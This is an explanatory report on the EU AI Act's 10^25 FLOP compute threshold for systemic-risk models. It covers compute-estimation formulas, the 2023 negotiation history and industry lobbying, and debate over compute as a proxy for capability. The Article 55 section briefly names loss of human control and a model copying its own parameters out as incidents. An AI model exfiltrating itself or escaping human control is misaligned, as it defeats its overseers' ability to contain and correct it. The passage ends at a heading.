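# Industry positions on the EU AI Act's compute threshold for systemic-risk models

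## What is the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and what happens to a model that crosses it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. Chapter V regulates the large models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral train and that other firms build into products. Every provider of such a model must produce some documentation. For the smaller group of models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", providers must also test for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

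The Act identifies systemic-risk models mainly by how much computation went into training them. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model is among the most capable in existence. A provider that disagrees has to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since before the Act became law, developers have argued about whether computation is a fair proxy for capability, what should count towards the total, and whether the threshold is too low.

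### General-purpose models and training compute

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many different products. A typical example is the model behind a chatbot, which drafts letters, writes code and translates. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

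FLOP here means floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs on decimal numbers. The threshold is a total number of operations, whereas the similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. Processing each token requires arithmetic with most or all of the parameters, and training compute is the sum of all that arithmetic.

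Training compute grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data. The European Commission says it uses this measure because a single figure captures both and providers can calculate it fairly easily. The Commission also concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

### Article 51, step by step

Article 51 determines which general-purpose models are systemic-risk models. The version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026, has three paragraphs.

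Under paragraph 1, a model can enter the class in either of two ways. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is to assess with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Under point (b), the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). It must base that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which, according to the Commission, include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. A model with modest training compute and a very large user base could therefore still end up in the class.

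Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission therefore does not need to test a model above the threshold. A provider that considers its model an exception has to supply the evidence, in a procedure known as rebuttal. Article 51(3) provides for the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, which it adopts alone but which Parliament or the member states in the Council can block.

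The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative, and the European Commission says explicitly that it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. An unchanged model can meet the definition at release but not two years later, if competitors have released more capable models by then. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the Commission accepted that the list of systemic-risk models may change over time for this reason, and added that only a handful of companies were then developing such models.

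The threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it, while the frontier it is meant to mark keeps advancing. Many industry objections start from this mismatch between a relative definition and a fixed number.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of firms that build on the model. Under point (a), a model without high-impact capabilities therefore cannot pose systemic risk as the Act defines it, however much damage someone might do with it.

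Point (a) could also apply to a model *below* 10^25 FLOP that matched the best models on tests. In practice, little can happen to such a model unless its provider cooperates or the European Commission issues a decision. The Commission's 2025 guidelines recognise only two events that oblige a provider to notify the Commission, unless a delegated act adds others. The first is crossing 10^25 FLOP. The second is modifying another firm's systemic-risk model, by fine-tuning or otherwise, using more than a third of the original model's training compute.

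### How to estimate training compute

Providers can estimate a model's training compute from its design or from the hardware used to train it. The European Commission accepts both methods, and any other that is accurate to within 30%.

For a dense language model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the design-based method comes down to a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

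In the approximation C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4. The rule ignores some smaller terms that depend on the length of the text the model processes at once, but these hardly matter for large models.

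Llama 3.1 405B makes a good test, because Meta published both inputs and its own total. The Llama Team at Meta (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describe a dense model with 405 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

The rule's result matches Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the threshold, so a 30% error would still leave the model well above it. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage on raw text, and excludes any compute Meta used to tune the model afterwards.

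By the same formula, a dense model of this size reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through Meta's run. If we take Meta's round figure of 15 trillion tokens for its training data, the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. With that much data, a dense model crosses the threshold at around 110 billion parameters.

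In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so applying the rule to the full parameter count gives a total far above the arithmetic the chips actually performed. The usual fix is to count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does in its estimates for other developers' models. This can change which side of the threshold an estimate falls on. For a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate falls from 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold, to 3.6 × 10^24, well under it, when only active parameters are counted.

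The hardware-based method does not need to know anything about the model:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is roughly N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, or the average share of that peak the chips reached. One European Commission example is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, its training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run needs about 5.6 million H100-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is a little over three weeks on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

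Utilisation is the least reliable input to the calculation. Developers can measure it from their logs, but outsiders usually have to guess, and guessing 50% when the true figure was 35% overstates the total by more than 40%. Neither formula specifies which stages of development to count, such as fine-tuning or generating synthetic training data, and developers and the Commission have disagreed about much of what the Act's word "cumulative" covers.

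### What follows from crossing the line

The table lists what the Act requires of three kinds of provider. The middle column covers models whose developers publish the parameters and allow anyone to use, change and redistribute them.

| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model under a free and open-source licence | Systemic-risk model, whatever its licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
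| Give information to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, with adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
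| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

Under *Article 52*, a provider must first notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement or of it becoming known that it will. Since developers allocate computing power before they start a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before pre-training begins. A company that planned to repeat Meta's run would therefore have to notify the Commission long before it had a working model. The notice must contain the estimate to two significant figures and the method behind it. The provider submits any arguments for rebuttal with the notice, and the systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers them. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the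 provider. The Commission must also keep a public list of systemic-risk models.

Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the official consolidated text, sets out four substantive duties. First, providers must evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harmful things, and document the results. Second, they must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission, as quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, means large-scale harms: incidents involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. Third, providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office,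 the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission counts as such an incident the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out. Fourth, providers must secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks continues for as long as the model is in use, not just at release. This is because the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model.

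Losing the open-source exemption matters most to companies that give their models away, such as Meta, which released the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B to the public. Below the threshold, a developer that does this under a licence that meets the Act's conditions does not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but above it these requirements apply whatever the licence.

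Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to all providers of general-purpose models, so crossing 10^25 FLOP does not raise it, but does add duties that a provider can be fined for breaching.

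### Dates and enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These would include Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the starting dates for general-purpose models (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It also left the 10^25 threshold in Article 51 unchanged.

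The European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks fail, it can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, order measures to reduce risk, impose a fine, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office sent requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, on safety, security and outside evaluation, went to recipients the Commission has not named, though its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. These requests are a preliminary step and do not establish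 a breach.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out providers' duties but leaves much of the detail on how to meet them to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third applies to providers of systemic-risk models and gives them a way to show that they meet the Article 55 duties. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the start of enforcement, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

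A company that does not sign the Code must meet the same legal duties by other means. The European Commission expects it to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Signing is not a legal safe harbour, however. Only compliance with harmonised European standards, which are to replace the Code once they exist, will give providers a formal presumption that they conform to the Act.

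## Where did the number come from, and what did developers say before it became law?

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 had no compute threshold and almost no rules for general-purpose models. Their suppliers only had to cooperate with the firms that built regulated AI systems on them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how the rules changed over the next two years. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed its approach as its presidency rotated. Slovenia left general-purpose AI out, France gave it a separate title in the draft, and the position adopted on 6 December 2022 extended some of the rules for high-risk uses to it, though a provider could avoid these by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. ChatGPT had come out a few days earlier, and the European Parliament, which had moved more slowly, had time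 to react. In June 2023 it voted for duties on every "foundation model", the usual name at the time for what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model.

Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to merge the two positions in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise based on ranking models by how powerful they were.

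### The tiers of October 2023

On 17 October the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a note, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), with possible compromises in an annex. Under these compromises, every provider of a foundation model would have to document and evaluate it. Providers of "very capable foundation models" would also have to run a system for assessing and mitigating risks, and regularly submit their models to outside testers vetted by a new AI Office. Providers of general-purpose systems used "at scale" in the EU would face much the same extra duties because of the number of people those systems reached.

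The presidency defined a very capable model as one whose abilities go beyond the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. It accepted that nobody had the tools to measure this, so it used a proxy that researchers had suggested, training compute. It gave no figure, but it wanted the threshold set at the level expected of the best models due out in 2024 and 2025, so that the rule would fit the frontier when the Act took effect.

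The presidency acknowledged that this proxy came from very recent research on language models alone and would need updating as training grew more efficient. It therefore added three safeguards that remain in Articles 51 and 52: providers can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, models below the threshold can still be designated as posing systemic risk, and the threshold can be updated.

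Besides compute, the presidency suggested two measures of a very capable model, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications that firms had built on it. For systems at scale, it suggested counting users, with provisional limits of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. The 24 October trilogue made progress but reached no agreement, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reported that the Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, then drafted four criteria with firm thresholds.

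### Google's case against size thresholds

Google objected to the tiers in an October 2023 non-paper, an informal, non-binding position document. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, put the document online under its title, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google's first preference was no new tiers. It wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI only where someone deployed it for a high-risk use, close to the governments' 2022 position. For the most advanced models, it proposed that the Commission write a code of practice with industry and AI experts.

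Google asked negotiators to reject outright the tier for systems at scale. It argued that nobody had identified a specific risk that came with scale, and that the category grouped together kinds of AI with very different abilities. The tier also overlapped with the one for very capable models, so developers would not know which rules applied to them.

On compute, Google conceded that larger models had so far tended to be more capable. But it argued that this holds only while the architecture, training algorithm and dataset stay the same, and that developers keep changing all three. It pointed to small models that performed surprisingly well, such as Meta's LLaMA and Mistral 7B, and to "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's behaviour instead of a standard dataset. It also cited LoRA, which is weaker evidence because it reduces the compute needed to adapt an existing model, not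 the compute needed to train the original. Google concluded that any compute threshold would miss some less powerful but unsafe models, even if the Commission updated it regularly.

Google gave the example of two models trained with the same number of FLOP, one much safer than the other. The developer of the safer model checks its data for accuracy, gaps and bias, tests the model continuously for safety and keeps evaluating it after release. The other developer does none of this to the same standard.

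The example shows that compute doesn't measure how careful a developer has been. The Spanish presidency, however, had proposed using it for a different purpose, to identify the models whose developers must test them and reduce the risks. If both models in Google's example were large enough, both developers would have these duties. The rule would require little extra work from the careful developer and make the careless one catch up.

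Google objected to counting users partly on practical grounds. A provider learns the number only after release, the number keeps changing, and nobody had explained how to count the users of a model that many other firms have built into their own products. Google also doubted that popularity indicates danger, since millions of people might use one model for trivial tasks while a few decision-makers in a critical sector could do great harm with another. It accepted that known risks become more likely to cause harm as use spreads. It similarly rejected the amount of training data as an indicator, because models trained on little data can be risky and firms can fine-tune a large model for riskier uses. It added that counting high-risk applications would put providers under two sets of rules with two enforcers.

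Google proposed judging models by their performance in tests. "Think of crash tests for cars", it wrote, rather than inspections of how the factory builds them. Tests would also account for safety features the developer had added. If negotiators insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted it based on a model's overall capabilities, as measured by evaluations of its outputs. The Act would state only the aim of addressing new risks from new capabilities, and voluntary codes would settle which tests to use and which models fell in scope.

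The main difficulty with this plan is that, as Google admitted in the same document, performance evaluations were "not commonly established or defined" and the field was very young. Google said that if lawmakers had already written particular methods into the Act, those would be out of date. It also warned that capability is not the same as risk, because a weaker model can do more harm in the wrong setting or after someone removes its safety filters. The presidency had turned to compute because no agreed test existed, and Google did not have one to offer either. The crash-test comparison is also weak because outside bodies crash-test cars, whereas Google called compulsory external testing unworkable if it applied whether or not anyone had identified a risk.

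### Mistral, the three governments and other developers

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, the French developer of one of the small models that Google had cited, opposed any regulation of the model itself. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in a November 2023 statement, part of which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He argued that governments ban malware written in the programming language C and strengthen networks, but don't regulate C itself. In his view, a language model was a more abstract tool for programming computers than C, and nothing in its behaviour justified new rules.

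If Mensch was right, the choice of metric hardly mattered, because a threshold on test scores would still regulate the model itself, so Google's fallback would not have satisfied him. In December 2023, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, argued the opposite in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, saying that it is cheaper to correct a fault once in the model than a thousand times in the products built on it. The comparison with C is weakest here, because a model may supply some of the malicious idea and the skill that a programmer has to bring to C.

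The French, German and Italian governments took a position close to Mensch's. Bareis (2023), a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, dates the deadlock to 10 November, when the three refused to accept stricter rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act update*, 2023) and argued that the Act should regulate applications, not the technology. They wanted no penalties at first, and later only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*, drawing on the news site Euractiv). An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

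Two law firms linked the governments' resistance to binding rules to national industry. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed it to pressure from domestic AI companies, and Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* attributed it to a fear that French and German developers would be at a competitive disadvantage. Neither firm linked companies to a particular compute figure.

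Other companies left little on record about compute. Microsoft's *Trilogue recommendations* (2023) date from September, before the presidency's note. Microsoft criticised the governments' 2022 text for burdening low-risk systems and welcomed the Parliament's more targeted rules for foundation models, so it did not share Mensch's objection to regulating models themselves. The trade association DOT Europe complained in *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* that the criteria for "highly capable" and "high impact" models had no clear link to the level of risk. No public statement on the compute criterion by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or the German developer Aleph Alpha has surfaced from those weeks.

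### From 10^26 to 10^25

On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that, in Taylor Wessing's summary, kept the tiers and weakened the rules. The draft annexed to the presidency's next note to ambassadors, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (28 November 2023), presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP (misprinted as "10~26"). A model could also enter the class through its reach, which the draft presumed once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The earlier threshold of 45 million end users was dropped. Ambassadors were due to discuss the draft on 1 December. Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* noted that France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach.

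The United States had chosen the same number a month earlier, when President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European threshold would instead bring duties to assess and reduce risks. The presidency's note does not cite the order, so it is unclear whether the match was a coincidence.

By 6 December the European threshold was ten times lower. The think tank Open Future published that day's draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which set the compute presumption at 10^25 FLOP and dropped the one based on reach. The paragraph on designation still referred to the deleted criterion, so the drafters had evidently worked in a hurry.

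| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | Yes, at the level of the best models expected in 2024/25 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Presumption from user numbers | 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, for systems at scale | 10,000 business users | None |
| Provider can rebut the presumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator can designate a model below the line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
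| How the threshold changes | Update after consultation | Implementing act | Delegated act |

The last row also shows a concession by the governments. They preferred implementing acts, which give member states more say while the Commission drafts a measure, and the presidency had warned them that it might have to yield to the Parliament on some of these.

The tenfold cut affected Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released the following year. Its training compute is above the December threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the November threshold of 10^26. A dense model of that size would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

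No published document names the person or institution that lowered the figure, or explains why. The draft of 6 December marks its changes against an earlier "Commission compromise proposal", which shows that the Commission was closely involved in the drafting but not who chose the number. Kutterer noted in January 2024 that the Commission's own proposal was not public. Over the same eight days, standardised model evaluation, which the November draft had required of every provider, became a duty for systemic-risk models only, and adversarial testing also became a duty for those models. Negotiators may have agreed to a lower threshold in exchange for lighter duties on models below it, although nothing published confirms this.

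On the Monday after the deal of 8 December, Commission officials told journalists that they had picked the figure to capture roughly the frontier models of the time, and that the scientific literature associated it with the most advanced models, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. They called it an initial threshold that could go up or down. They also said that the negotiators had not discussed whether it would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, and that companies would have to work out their own compute totals. The Commission later described the same aim in its questions and answers, and added an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

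In October the presidency had wanted to set the threshold at the level of models that did not yet exist. The Commission instead described a threshold at the level of models already on the market, and a lower number suits that aim better.

At the time, some critics thought even 10^25 was too high. Hacker believed only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted 10^24, which he expected to cover GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, and he urged the Commission to make the change by delegated act. To answer the objection about cost, he cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which estimated compliance costs for models of that size at roughly 1% of development costs.

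### Which requests the final text met

Google got most of what it wanted on user numbers. The tier for systems at scale and the automatic presumption based on reach were both dropped, although Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported that the number of business users remained among the criteria for designating individual models. The regular external testing that the presidency had proposed in October was also dropped. The December draft requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to carry it out.

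Google did not get its main request on compute, since the presumption stayed. The legal test is closer to Google's fallback position, because it depends on capabilities and uses compute only as a presumption. But the presidency's note proposing the compute threshold had already included a rebuttable presumption of capability, with room to update it. Those features therefore cannot count as concessions to Mensch or the three governments, who spoke out afterwards, and Google had not asked for a right of rebuttal in its non-paper.

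Mensch and the three governments did not get rid of rules for models, but they did get codes of practice as a way to comply with binding duties. Agence Europe, in *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, judged the outcome close to the Commission's attempted compromise between the Spanish tiers and the codes of conduct the three governments wanted. That is reasonable evidence that the governments influenced the form of the rules. The evidence that companies did is thinner and rests mainly on the law firms' accounts of why the governments resisted.

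The threshold fell in the last days of the negotiation, bringing more developers within reach of the strictest duties, so the change does not fit a simple account of successful lobbying. None of the company documents from those weeks proposes a figure, as Google and Mensch were arguing against having one at all. Those who later asked for 10^26 were asking for the number in the presidency's draft of 28 November.

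## Is training compute a good measure of a model's capability and risk?

In October 2023, Google argued that compute tracks capability only while architecture, algorithms and data stay the same. There was little evidence then on how fast those three would change, but there is more now. A model trained with a third of the threshold compute has outperformed one trained with almost four times the threshold, and OpenAI has probably released a flagship model that took less training compute than its predecessor. Defenders of the threshold reply that it only has to pick out models for a closer look. That is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on which models the threshold misses.

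### From compute to capability to risk

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, which researchers have found by training the same kind of model at many sizes. As compute goes up, the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) falls along a smooth curve, roughly

L(C) ≈ L_min + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and L_min is the floor below which more compute can't reduce the loss. The positive constants a and b are fitted to experiments and hold only for a particular architecture, training method and dataset. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above L_min by the same proportion. A better algorithm changes the constants, so the curve can't be used to compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model, which is essentially Google's objection.

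In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the use of compute in regulation but call it "a very crude proxy for risk". Its relationship to risk is indirect, since compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and these correlations are imperfect. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse on a few tasks, and that some abilities seem to jump as loss falls smoothly. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and people rely on it more, but it also makes fewer mistakes and is harder to trick. According to Heim and Koessler, nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

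In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One of her main objections was that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. If governments wanted thresholds anyway, she recommended that the thresholds change over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

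Heim and Koessler responded to Hooker in the August 2024 revision of their paper. They agreed that the problems she raised were real, but thought she had misdescribed existing rules and overlooked what a threshold is for. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Both sides wrote before the first widely used "reasoning" models came out, and the evidence since then supports Hooker's points about techniques more than it supports her conclusion.

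### How much less compute does the same capability take each year?

Algorithmic efficiency is the developers' oldest objection and the easiest to put numbers on. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared models released between 2012 and 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year and usually gets rounded to 3. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed to match an older model after t years is

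C_t = C_0 / g^t

If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026, one twenty-seventh of the EU threshold.

The result is very sensitive to g, and estimates of g vary widely. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed at a gain of about 4 times a year.

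| Estimate | Gain per year | FLOP needed in 2026 to match 10^25 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8× | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8× | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Rounded figure | 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3× | 6.8 × 10^22 |

The figures in the last column differ by a factor of about 30. At the fast end, the compute needed falls below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

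Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is quite different from measuring whether a model can find software vulnerabilities or help someone make a pathogen. The gains they found also may not carry over to small training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) traced most of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. They concluded that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed.

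Even so, Google was clearly right that the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. The effect on the threshold depends on what lawmakers want it to detect. If they want it to cover every model as capable as the best models of 2023, 10^25 FLOP is already too high and becomes less suitable every year. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A 2026 model that matches the 2023 frontier on 4 × 10^23 FLOP is not at the 2026 frontier, so the definition excludes it, as the threshold does.

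The leading developers benefit from efficiency gains too. Amodei wrote that companies typically respond to these gains by spending more on training, because a more capable model is worth so much. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about 4 times a year, which would multiply it by 64 in three years. On the Act's own terms, then, efficiency gains undermine the threshold less than the growth of the largest training runs does.

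I think the objection is much stronger against the purpose of the rules than against their wording. A model that can help somebody build a weapon does not become safer because a competitor releases a better one. Regulators who worry about a fixed level of danger would need to lower the threshold over time, and the table shows how little they know about how fast to lower it.

One possible fix is to use "effective compute", which multiplies the operations performed by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use it yet. Someone would first have to choose a performance test for measuring efficiency. Using a technical measure such as loss would bring back most of the weaknesses of raw compute, and testing useful abilities would bring in the weaknesses of benchmarks.

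### DeepSeek's models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided a good test of the threshold around the turn of 2025, because it published the figures needed to work out its training compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters, the rule of thumb gives

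6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the threshold compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better overall than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 12 times as much. The presumption of systemic risk therefore applies to Llama 3.1 405B but not to V3.

V3 came out five months later, which explains a factor of about 1.6 of this gap at a threefold yearly gain. The rest reflects differences in how the two developers built their models, including Meta's choice of a dense design. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, called V3 an expected point on the industry's cost curve because it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Even if V3 was expected, it shows that ranking two contemporary models by compute can put them in the wrong order.

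In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which started from the same pre-trained V3 model. DeepSeek trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to a problem and the training program rewards those that reach the right answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems and R1 solved 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's o1 at 79.2%. DeepSeek later said the extra training cost $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3's training. If compute was roughly proportional to cost, R1's total across all stages of training was about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the Act's threshold of 10^25.

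These scores show a large gain in one important ability at about a twentieth of the cost of the original run, but they don't show that R1 matched o1 at everything. The developer reported them itself, the test had only 30 problems, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

DeepSeek also tested distillation, which Google had raised in 2023. It used about 800,000 examples curated with R1 to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6%. It trailed R1 by more on graduate-level science questions than on AIME, scoring 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. This makes sense because a small model can learn a method of reasoning from a few hundred thousand examples more easily than it can learn a large body of knowledge.

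Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators assume distilling an existing model can reduce the training compute needed by up to about ten times. On that assumption, a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained from scratch with 10^25. But distillation still requires a teacher model, and if the teacher is above the threshold, its provider has had to test it and so has already examined abilities that the student might inherit. The student also tends to be slightly less capable than its teacher. Distillation is therefore more a way to spread capabilities than to reach the frontier, which the Act's systemic-risk rules are mostly about.

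### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

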